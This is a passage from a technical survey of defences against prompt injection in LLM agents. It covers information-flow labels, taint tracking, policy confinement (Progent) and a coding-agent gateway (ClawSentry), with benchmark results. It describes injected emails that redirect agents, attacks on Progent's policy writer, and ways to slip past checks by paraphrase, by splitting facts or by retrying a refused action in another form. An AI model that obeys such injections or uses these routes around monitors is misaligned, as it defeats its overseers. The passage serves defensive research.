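The method fails when it has nothing independent to compare with. On one set of 99 harmless browser tasks, the protected agent completed about half and the unprotected agent more than 90%. A classifier also returns tasks such as "follow the instructions on screen" to the user for more detail, and it would probably return the ten-item email too. A person may still be able to endorse that email, for example because they remember asking a colleague for the list.

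### Counting interventions

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much human help an agent needs. Let $\tau_i$ be the sequence of tool calls that the agent makes on task $i$, and let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of those calls that fail the policy check and therefore need a person. With $n$ tasks, of which the agent completes the set $C$, the intervention load is

$$\text{load} = \sum_{i \in C} v(\tau_i)$$

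and the completion rate with at most $k$ interventions per task is

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i \in C : v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\big|$$

Suppose an agent completes one task with no interventions, completes another with two, and fails a third after five. Its load is 2. TCR@0 and TCR@1 are both one third. TCR@2 and TCR@∞, the rate with unlimited interventions, are both two thirds. The prompt also counts each endorsement as one intervention.

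The load leaves out failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a user would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. But they report that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting forbidden actions, and a real user would have had to deal with some of those requests before giving up. The load is also a total, so an agent can lower it by completing fewer tasks. TCR@$k$ doesn't have this problem, but the researchers calculated it from runs in which every request went through, so TCR@0 doesn't show whether an agent that met a refusal would have found another way to complete the task.

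The measures support judging exposure-based defences by comparing protected and unprotected agents under the same approval conditions. Earlier papers, including the FIDES paper, compared the protected agent's TCR@0 with an unprotected agent's TCR@∞. The protected agent had to work without help, while the unprotected one made consequential calls that a cautious user would have wanted to approve. With o3-mini, the basic agent completes 62.5% of AgentDojo's tasks if a person approves every consequential call, but only 24.3% if nobody can approve any. FIDES completes 64.3% and 50.1% under the same two conditions. Its labels therefore don't reduce the number of completed tasks when conditions are equal, and they roughly double the number that the agent can finish alone.

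This comparison suits users who would otherwise approve every consequential call. For users who let an agent run unattended and rely on the model to resist attacks, the older comparison still describes the drawbacks of adopting FIDES.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tested every defence under both conditions with a current model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Flowsh extends labels to the command line by monitoring which files and websites each command touches. The table shows results on 17 office tasks, each run three times. The ideal approver rejects exactly the calls that an attack has influenced. In the attack tests, the attacker controls the model's output as soon as the injected text reaches the model.

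| Defence | Completed, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox (allows everything) | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

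With an ideal approver, Flowsh's task completion rate is 8 percentage points lower than the lax sandbox's, and it needs less than a fifth as many approvals. Without an approver, its completion rate is 35 points lower. The losses all come from tasks that involve untrusted data, where it completed 12 of 33 runs. It completed all 18 runs of the other tasks. It still completed more tasks than the strict sandbox, whose permissions are fixed, and both stopped every attack. This is fairly direct evidence for letting permissions depend on what the agent has read, although 17 tasks is a small sample.

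### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues compared PRUDENTIA with FIDES and with a basic agent that has no labels and needs approval for every consequential call. The table gives averages over repeated runs without attacks.

| Model | Agent | Completed without intervention (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited interventions (TCR@∞) | Intervention load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
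| | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

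The paper's main text focuses on o3-mini and o4-mini. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA roughly halves the number of human interventions per completed task, from about one for every two tasks to about one for every four. With unlimited interventions, it completes slightly fewer tasks than FIDES, but the 2.5-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs. FIDES already completes more tasks when the user allows three interventions per task (73.6% against 72.4%), so PRUDENTIA's advantage is in completing tasks with little or no human help.

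The results for the other two models, given in an appendix, are more striking. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needs less than a fifth as many interventions as FIDES and completes 72.7% of tasks with none. With GPT-4o, it needs more interventions than FIDES and completes fewer tasks without any. GPT-4o is the oldest of the four models and the only one that doesn't reason at length before answering, and it may have revealed text or requested endorsement unnecessarily. Since PRUDENTIA relies on the model to plan well, the GPT-5 result is probably the better guide to how the system would perform with current models.

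Labels reduce the load even when the agent doesn't plan around policies. When the researchers added labels and checks to the basic agent, so that it needed approval only for calls that failed the policy, the load with o3-mini fell from 48.2 to 32.4 with the same tasks completed. PRUDENTIA reduces the load further in two ways. On tasks that don't depend on the content of untrusted text, it avoids revealing that text unnecessarily, and its unaided completion rate is up to 25% higher than FIDES's. On tasks that do depend on the content, choosing between endorsement and approval reduces the load by a factor of up to 2.5.

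Planning makes tasks slower and more expensive. With o4-mini, the average banking task took 7.9 turns, compared with 3.4 under FIDES. With GPT-4o, a workspace task cost 3.9 cents instead of 1.7. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, and much of the extra input is a long prompt that the provider can cache.

### Results in the browser

WASP is a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use a web browser. The user wants the agent to post a comment or upvote a post on a simulated GitLab or Reddit site. The attacker places text in a forum post or an issue to divert the agent to one of 21 other goals. With two phrasings of each attack, there are 84 test cases in total.

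Kolluri and colleagues labelled user-writable content as untrusted and content supplied by the site itself, such as buttons, as trusted. They counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent, even if the agent never reached the attacker's goal. Attacks on the basic agent succeeded in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit, depending on the model. No attack succeeded against PRUDENTIA. It also needed no interventions, while the basic agent needed an average of 1 to 3.7 approvals per task.

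PRUDENTIA also usually completed more tasks than the basic agent. With o3-mini on Reddit, it completed 58.3% of tasks, while the basic agent completed 25.0%. PRUDENTIA did better there because it never saw the injected instructions, so they could not confuse it. On GitLab with the same model, both completed 72.9%.

These results provide little evidence about planning or endorsement. An agent can post a comment or click an upvote button without reading the post, so it never has to choose between endorsement and approval. Kolluri and colleagues expect FIDES to perform similarly and left it out of the comparison. WASP does show that hiding untrusted text works well in a browser when someone has labelled the page correctly.

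### Labels, approvers and model mistakes

Correct labels are hard to get on a real website. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that a shopping page mixes the shop's own text with strangers' reviews and the customer's private messages, and that only the site's operator knows which is which. They propose that operators add labels to the page's code. WASP has no such labels and limits each harmless task to one site, so they tested the idea on 28 linked websites they built with a correct label for every element. Their agent completed 67% to 86% of harmless tasks, depending on the model, and blocked every attack. But on a site the user trusts, unlabeled elements count as trusted, so an operator who forgets to label the reviews exposes the agent to any attacks in them.

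Seip and colleagues start from the opposite default and hide everything that their rules don't identify as trusted. They compared the two approaches on hand-labelled screens, with language models writing the rules. Hiding only what the rules marked as untrusted left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text visible on web pages. Hiding everything by default left none visible, but it also hid more than half of the trusted content, which may include buttons the agent needs.

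In practice, labels may be much coarser. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for GitHub's coding agent that treat files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. Text that an employee copies from a public web page into a private repository would become trusted without anyone endorsing it. The post lists PRUDENTIA's main idea, telling the planner about labels and policies, as future work.

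The second assumption is that people decide correctly. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues treat successful attacks as impossible by design, partly because they assume that a person would stop any harmful call they were asked to approve. They measure how often the agent interrupts someone, but not how often that person is wrong. An attacker can't prevent a request from appearing, because ordinary code triggers it, but might influence what it shows. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work and suggest that they display the data's label and origin. The Flowsh researchers say it is still unverified whether such information helps people decide. Fewer requests may make people more attentive, but if a user misses an injected instruction while endorsing an email, they won't get another chance to catch it in the remaining calls.

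The third assumption is that human approval is needed only to stop attacks. Approval requests also catch mistakes, such as when an agent misunderstands the user and is about to pay the wrong invoice. PRUDENTIA lets that payment through because no untrusted text influenced it, and the measures count the missing request as a gain. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. A company that requires approval for payments to prevent errors or satisfy a regulator would have to keep those requests, so its intervention load would be higher than the table shows.

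## NeuroTaint: tracing which data influenced an action

FIDES and PRUDENTIA preserve the agent's access to tools by keeping untrusted text out of its context. Once such text enters the context, they treat every later action as tainted, even if it has nothing to do with the text. Other designs try to restrict only the actions that untrusted text influenced. One is NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that Cai, Wen and colleagues present in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026). These designs take fewer tools away from the agent, but they depend on an estimate of influence that can be wrong.

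### Over-tainting

Suppose an agent reads a newsletter in the morning, and in the afternoon the user asks it to move a meeting. Under FIDES's conservative rule, the context is still untrusted, so the agent can't change the calendar without approval. Security researchers call this over-tainting or label creep, and it happens quickly. If one tool result in ten is untrusted, and the untrusted results arrive at random, the chance that the context is still trusted after 20 results is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

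*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) makes a serious argument for the conservative rule. Whether text an agent has read influenced its later decisions is undecidable in general, so the paper treats the agent as contaminated from its first exposure until an outside procedure clears it, and the model may not clear its own output. *GIF* (2026), a project at Columbia University's DAPLab, starts from the related point that any token in a model's input can influence any token in its output.

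For a single step, however, one can remove a document, run the model again and compare the results. But removing almost any text changes the output's probabilities a little, so someone has to decide how much influence counts. DAPLab therefore proposes measuring the strength of influence instead of marking text as simply trusted or untrusted.

### Rerunning the model without the untrusted text

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, set a threshold for influence. The model first produces an output $y$ from the request $x$ and the full context $C$. The system then calculates how likely the model would have been to produce the same output from $C'$, the part of the context with a more permissive label, such as trusted. It accepts the smaller context if

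$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C') - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda$$

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds the output, and $\lambda$ is the tolerated increase. In one example, a user asks for the population of New York City, and a trusted and an untrusted web page both give about the same figure. The model can answer from the trusted page alone, so the answer doesn't need an untrusted label.

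If the test succeeds, the system discards the original output, runs the model again on $C'$ and returns the new output with the more permissive label. A wrong estimate can make the answer worse, but it can't put untrusted text into an answer labelled as trusted, because the second run doesn't include that text. If an attack has changed the original output, for instance by adding a payment to the attacker, that output will normally be very unlikely given the trusted context. It then keeps its untrusted label, and a policy can block it.

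The researchers tested this on 40 short agent conversations with Llama 2 models. In 20 of them, the answer didn't need the untrusted document. The system correctly identified 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one, compared with 9 and 16 when the researchers asked the models which documents they had used. On a harder set of questions about news articles, the system found the better label in about 57% of the 647 cases where one was available.

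An attacker can still make the agent lose its tools by adding distracting text that changes the first output, which keeps the label from improving. The search also needs many more model calls when there are many labels. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead at 16 to 64 calls per output with four to six levels of labels.

### Screening the context before each step

RTBAS reduces this to one extra screening pass. Before each step, a screener marks the parts of the context that the next action needs. The system joins their labels, masks any content whose label is more restrictive than the joined label, and lets the model choose a tool call from what remains. If the joined label violates the policy for that call, the user has to confirm the call.

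In the calendar example, the screener should mark the newsletter as irrelevant. The system then masks it, and the agent can move the meeting. The mask applies only to that step, so the agent can read the newsletter again later. An agent under RTBAS loses a tool for the steps that depend on untrusted text and gets it back afterwards. If the user instead wants an email summary sent to the manager, the emails are relevant, so all text with the same untrusted label stays visible, including any attack, and the user has to approve the message.

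Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a language model to identify which passages matter. The other uses attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the input contributes to the output. GPT-4o's attention scores are not public, so the researchers ran a small open model on the same text and trained a classifier on its scores. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data.

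Their claim that screening mistakes cannot compromise security, because the model doesn't see masked text, is nearly right. Untrusted text can't dictate the arguments of a call that the model makes from trusted text alone, but it can still influence whether the screener masks text, much as an attacker can influence a one-bit answer in FIDES.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One injection escaped the tracking because it was in text the user had written, which the researchers had labelled as trusted. The 2% loss of completed tasks reported in the paper's summary was measured under attack, when the unprotected agent also fails tasks. Without attacks, the loss was 10% with the model as screener and 7.4% with attention scores. Completion in the Slack suite fell to 22% and 33%, because many of its tasks require the agent to act on website content. The researchers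 skipped every call that needed confirmation, so more tasks would have been completed if a user had approved some of them. The screeners also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks.

### From source to sink

NeuroTaint estimates which data influenced an agent's action without masking anything. It records the agent's run and examines it afterwards, so it doesn't remove tools itself. An application could run similar checks before a tool call and use the results to decide when to remove tools, but Cai and colleagues tested only the analysis after the run.

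The developer lists the sources (tools that may return an attacker's text) and the sinks (tools that can take consequential actions). In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads an email that poses as a policy update and tells the agent to forward all mail to an outside address. Later the agent calls `forward_email` with `compliance@attacker.io` as the destination and an ordinary customer message as the body.

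When the agent reads the policy email, NeuroTaint adds the event to a graph, labels the content with its source and attaches a unique random marker. The label stays with the content when the agent saves that content to memory, so NeuroTaint can connect a document read on Monday with an action on Thursday. When the agent calls `forward_email`, NeuroTaint uses the graph to find every source that could have reached the call.

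NeuroTaint then compares each source with the call's arguments, looking for the marker, shared wording and similar meaning. It also compares the arguments with short chunks of the source, since one malicious paragraph may have little effect on the overall similarity of a long page. The customer message has nothing in common with the policy email, so NeuroTaint finds no link through these comparisons.

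Finally, NeuroTaint replaces the policy email with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. The prediction is no, so NeuroTaint reports that the email influenced the action. Siddiqui and colleagues rerun the agent instead of predicting what it would have done.

### Results on TaintBench

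Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark with 20 scenarios in each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, untrusted content influences the sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and used the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with only one baseline, FIDES.

| Scenario family | Influence? | Cases | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
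|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker copied exactly | Yes | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Wording copied or nearly copied | Yes | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Content recoverable only from fragments | Yes | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | Yes | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Borderline similarity in meaning | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Source marked trusted or left unlabelled | Yes | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed through memory or another agent | Yes | 30 | 28 | 5 |
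| Decision changed without copied text | Yes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Source and sink both present but unrelated | No | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean control runs | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Same topic by coincidence | No | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Facts the model already knew | No | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 same-topic cases, which accounted for most of its false alarms. In a live system, an agent that wrote a sales report from a trusted file could lose its sending tool because it had also read an untrusted page about sales.

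The FIDES column is poor evidence of how well FIDES itself works. Its conservative rule is designed to produce most of the false alarms, since it reacts to exposure rather than influence. The misses are harder to explain, because with correct labels the rule taints every sink that follows an untrusted source in the same context. Yet the tested version flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, probably because it was not connected to them properly. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses.

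The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour. NeuroTaint's large advantage therefore appears only on a benchmark that its own developers designed around the distinction between exposure and influence. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of evidence and actions in a run.

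They also distinguish between influencing a decision and justifying it. A correct invoice can both cause an action and justify it, while a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Finding influence therefore isn't enough to decide whether to block an action. Cai and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review NeuroTaint's 203 flagged cases. It blocked 179 of the 187 real flows and none of the false alarms. But the scoring treated every real flow as one to block, so the test doesn't show whether the reviewer would allow a web summary that the user wanted.

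### Influence that leaves no text behind

*AgentArmor* (2025) separates data dependence, where an input affects a tool call's arguments, from control dependence, where it affects which tool the agent calls. With data dependence, the input and the arguments often share words or meaning that can be compared. With control dependence, the arguments may contain nothing suspicious, and the only evidence is that the agent would have acted differently without the input. Nobody observed that other run, and even a rerun without the input might not settle the question, because a language model may choose different actions on two runs with the same input.

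NeuroTaint missed 3 of the 40 cases of this kind, a smaller share than for repeated paraphrase, but the published examples look fairly easy. In one, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its research to `https://attacker.io/collect`, and the agent's next call contains that address. The policy email would normally have to contain the attacker's address too. A check on where the address came from, such as CaMeL's, could catch both attacks without predicting what the agent would otherwise have done.

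Removing one source at a time can also miss an attack that plants the same instruction in two documents the agent reads separately. Removing either document leaves the instruction in the other, so the judge could correctly conclude both times that the agent would have made the call anyway, and NeuroTaint would flag neither document. NeuroTaint also can't detect an instruction that makes the agent omit something, such as a deadline from a summary, because it starts from a sink call.

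### FlowSeal: checking what leaves

An agent can also reveal information through what it leaves unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who puts true and invented claims about a patient on a shared page and asks an agent working for the patient's therapist to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the remaining entries show the attacker which claims are true.

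Their defence, FlowSeal, protects confidential records against people who ask for them deceptively. Prompt injection is outside its threat model. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares data and checks the recipient. It allows calls to recipients the records' owner has approved and blocks calls to blacklisted ones, whatever the message contains. For unknown recipients, a separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the attacker's conversation with the agent, so a persuasive story about why the data is needed can't influence it directly.

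Under FlowSeal, each of eight attacks leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the confidential items. The deletion attack leaked 2.3%, compared with 54% to 76% under five defences that rely on prompts or model-based filters. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks under FlowSeal and 75.9% under the best of the other defences. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of items under a defence called PrivacyChecker and none under FlowSeal.

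Shim and colleagues also replaced the model's verdict with a fixed answer, which shows how much depends on it:

| Verdict for unknown recipients | Confidential items leaked in a shared-document attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Always blocking made the agent useless in this test, because every recipient was unknown and the records' owner ignored requests for permission. Letting the model judge instead recovered nearly all of the lost work with few extra leaks. But when the owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences tested, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

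The formal guarantee is correspondingly weak. Shim and colleagues prove that a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the model wrongly answers "safe". Paraphrases sometimes get past the model, and the researchers warn that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

Such errors matter more when an attacker can keep trying. NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the real flows on TaintBench. If a live version missed attacks at that rate and each attempt were independent, an attacker who got the agent to attempt ten harmful calls would have about a 49% chance that at least one went unnoticed. Repetition helps much less against Siddiqui and colleagues' system or RTBAS, because a call with a trusted label comes from a model that didn't see the attacker's text. But when a task needs untrusted text, both systems have to restrict the agent or ask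 the user. NeuroTaint's approach could allow some of those actions without asking, but a wrong estimate would then allow an attack too.

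## Progent and ClawSentry: rules that tighten during a session

FIDES and PRUDENTIA restrict a tool call based on the data behind it, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts calls based on the user's task. If the task doesn't need a call, ordinary code blocks it, whatever the agent has read. A language model writes a list of permitted calls at the start of the session and revises it as the agent learns more. It can remove calls freely, but adding one requires approval. ClawSentry (August 2026), a monitor for coding agents, blocks actions that look dangerous and records what it has refused, but it doesn't keep a list of permitted calls.

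### Progent's policy language

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, require a value to be on a list, or match text against a pattern. For example, a rule could allow payments only to two named accounts and only below a certain amount.

Before a call runs, Progent checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool, then those that allow them. It blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, Progent ends the session, asks the user, or sends the model an error message in place of the tool's result, depending on the policy. The researchers use the error message by default. It contains the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the user's task by other means, so an agent that has followed an injected instruction can still finish that task.

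Progent is more precise than AgentDojo's tool filter because its rules can set conditions on a tool's arguments, while the filter can only keep or remove whole tools. In GPT-4o results from an earlier version of the Progent paper, the unprotected agent completed 79.4% of tasks when not under attack, and 41.2% of attacks on it succeeded. The figures were 66.0% and 8.4% with the tool filter, and 76.3% and 2.2% with Progent.

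A company can also write generic policies that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and a task's own policy cannot permit a call that a generic policy forbids. If no generic rule mentions a call, Progent leaves the decision to the task's policy, so the paper is wrong to state that the two policies together never permit more than the generic policy alone. A company that wants to block a call in every task has to forbid it explicitly in a generic policy.

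### How the policy changes during a task

In the paper's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". A language model writes the initial policy from this request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The email turns out to ask for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy changes as follows:

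| Tool | Initial policy | After the agent reads the to-do email | After the agent looks up the Slack account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` | Only this sender and subject | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `read_emails` | Blocked | Only the 20 most recent emails | Unchanged |
| `get_slack_info` | Blocked | Allowed | Unchanged |
| `send_slack_msg` | Blocked | Allowed to any recipient | Only to `alice`, the user's account |
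| `send_email` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the agent tries, Progent blocks the call, and the agent still posts the summary.

A policy update takes two steps. After a tool call, a model decides whether the result might help refine the policy. It sees the call but not the result, so an attacker's text in the result can't influence this decision. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Its prompt warns that the result may contain malicious instructions, but this is weak protection because the model still has to read the attacker's text.

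Progent therefore compares each proposal with the current policy. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. A proposed policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to search for a call that $P'$ would allow and $P$ would not. If no such call exists, the proposal is a narrowing and Progent applies it. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another counts as an expansion because the old policy did not allow messages to the new one.

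In the example, someone has to approve the three added tools, while the restriction to `alice` takes effect without approval. If the injected instruction persuades the model to propose `send_email`, the solver flags that as an expansion too. Shi, He and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink:

$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \dots$$

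Progent stops allowing some calls because the task's needs have become clearer. It doesn't have to detect an attack to do this, and blocking an attack doesn't make its rules stricter.

The property doesn't guarantee that the remaining calls are harmless. In the example, the agent could message anyone on Slack until the lookup narrowed the rule. The remaining calls also may not be enough for the task, since a mistaken or manipulated narrowing can remove a call that the user needs. Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permitted calls, such as product text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, or attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

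Monotonic confinement applies within one task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, lists a similar property among five that such agents should preserve. An agent that resets after every task satisfies all five automatically, but one with lasting memory might not, for instance because a stored credential still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

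### Results with model-written and manual policies

In the current version of the paper, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The initial policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, model-written policies reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. Hand-written policies stopped all of them. In the earlier version, task completion under attack on this benchmark was roughly 68% to 71% with either kind of policy and 71% with no defence. *NOMOS* (2026) found that Progent's public code includes no hand-written policy files, so only the variant with model-written policies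 can be reproduced.

The 1.0% figure also provides little evidence about how well monotonic confinement works because, to simulate a careless user, the researchers configured Progent in that test to approve every expansion automatically. The agent's protection therefore came from the policy model's judgement about which calls to add. Denying every expansion produced a lower attack success rate.

The quality of that judgement depends heavily on the model. The earlier version of the paper compared six policy models on AgentDojo, with and without updates, while GPT-4o ran the agent. The table pools results from all four suites, with task completion measured without attacks.

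| Policy model | Tasks completed, no updates | Tasks completed, with updates | Attack success, no updates | Attack success, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 76.3% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.1% | 76.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 63.9% | 63.9% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.8% | 64.9% | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 64.9% | 2.1% | 19.4% |

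Updates improved both task completion and protection with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but let more attacks through with the other four models. With Llama, updates raised task completion by 3 percentage points but reduced protection by 17 points, presumably because the model added calls that the attacker had asked for. This is the best evidence in the paper for requiring approval. In the current version, attack success stayed below 5% with every policy model tested, even with automatic approval.

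### Attacks on the policy writer

An attacker who knows about Progent can address the planted text to the model that updates the policy. Shi, He and colleagues tried three such attacks in the earlier version, with GPT-4o as the policy model. One tried to prevent updates, and two tried to get the attacker's tool call onto the permitted list. Overall, the attacks succeeded 1.3%, 2.5% and 4.0% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the standard attack. However, one of them succeeded 12.5% of the time in the banking suite, and another succeeded 10% of the time in the travel suite.

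Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, independently repeated this kind of test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs, and an attack designed around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers don't draw strong conclusions from this because the model was weak, they used only one hand-written attack template, and they did not try attacks optimised by computer using the model's weights. They point out that twelve earlier defences, most with near-zero attack success on fixed benchmarks, mostly failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted. Those defences relied on the model or a detector to recognise malicious text. Progent's final check doesn't rely on this, but its policy writer does whenever nobody reviews the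 expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's updates for depending on prompt engineering and proposes that a separate, isolated model evaluate them. Isolation would help most if that model never saw the tool's result. But then it could not confirm that the to-do email asks for a Slack message, so it would have to reject some legitimate expansions or approve them without checking them.

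### Tasks whose needs emerge midway

A rule that only lets permissions shrink works well when the user's request reveals which tools the task needs, as it does in many AgentDojo tasks. For example, a request to pay the bill in a named file implies that the agent will read the file and send money. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds.

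All 60 of the benchmark's tasks require this. They cover shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, take 7.1 steps on average, and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. A policy written from the request "buy this item" might not include the login tool. The purchase then fails if Progent denies every expansion of the policy, but if it approves every expansion, an attacker's instruction on the same page can also add a tool. Alice's to-do list poses the same problem because the initial policy only allows finding the email.

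With GPT-4o, defences that depend on an initial plan, such as CaMeL and the tool filter, lost much of their ability to complete these tasks. Progent's completion rate also fell sharply, which the researchers attribute to the larger toolset. Tasks had an average of 33 tools, against AgentDojo's 20, which makes it harder to write an accurate policy. An overly narrow initial policy would do less damage if a reliable updater could widen it, so the two problems probably make each other worse.

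Shi, He and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions and needed the user's approval. But their generic policy always allowed read-only tools, and few of the benchmark's tasks reveal a need for new tools. An agent doing open-ended work would probably ask for approval more often.

When Progent does ask the user, the request is fairly easy to judge because it shows the specific calls to be added, while PRUDENTIA's endorsement covers a whole email. With the earlier ten-item list, the user could reject the rule that lets the agent send the contract to an outside address and approve the rest. The user loses this advantage if the rule allows messages to any recipient, as the Slack rule for Alice's to-do list did at first.

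### ClawSentry's session scope

Coding agents are harder to restrict with a list of permitted calls, because a single tool that runs shell commands can delete files, read passwords or contact a server. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway that checks each of a coding agent's actions before the agent carries it out. It works with Codex, Claude Code, Kimi CLI and Gemini CLI without changes to the agents. The main threat it addresses is a malicious skill, a third-party package of instructions and scripts that an agent installs to help with a kind of task. Attackers can also hide instructions in the material the agent works on.

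The gateway reviews each skill before its first use. After that, it allows each action, blocks it, or defers it to a person. Fixed rules settle most actions. A language model reviews unclear ones, and a second, longer review can inspect the workspace and the session's history using read-only tools. The model may raise the risk level the rules assigned, but lowering it requires a separate clearance that applies only to that action. No model can overturn a firm finding by the rules. ClawSentry also computes a numeric risk score, which mainly helps determine how closely to review an action.

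The operator, meaning the person or system that runs the agent, can also give each session a scope, which records the authority the task requires. ClawSentry accepts a scope only from the operator, so text in a file or a skill can't widen it. A check against the scope can turn an approval into a deferral or a block, but it can't reverse another check's refusal. This resembles Progent's monotonic confinement, except that the operator sets the limits in advance and no model revises them.

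The scope can also allow actions, because the operator can use it to declare that certain sensitive-looking locations are part of the job. In SkillsSafety, one of the researchers' benchmarks, tasks have to read and write files under system folders that the generic rules treat as sensitive, so the test software declared the required paths for each case. In real work, the operator would have to supply that information, and without it the rules would presumably block more of the agent's legitimate actions.

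### Remembering what was denied

Progent doesn't need to keep a record of refused calls, because every variant of a refused call is also missing from its list of allowed calls. ClawSentry permits actions that its checks don't flag as dangerous. After a refusal, an agent may therefore pursue the same goal in another form that the checks miss, because each attempt can look acceptable on its own.

ClawSentry translates each action into its effect, including what the action would do and to which target. When it refuses an action, it keeps a record of that effect for the rest of the session. Suppose it blocks a command that would delete a credentials file. If the agent later requests a script that would delete the same file, the script's effect matches the record, even though the two requests share little text.

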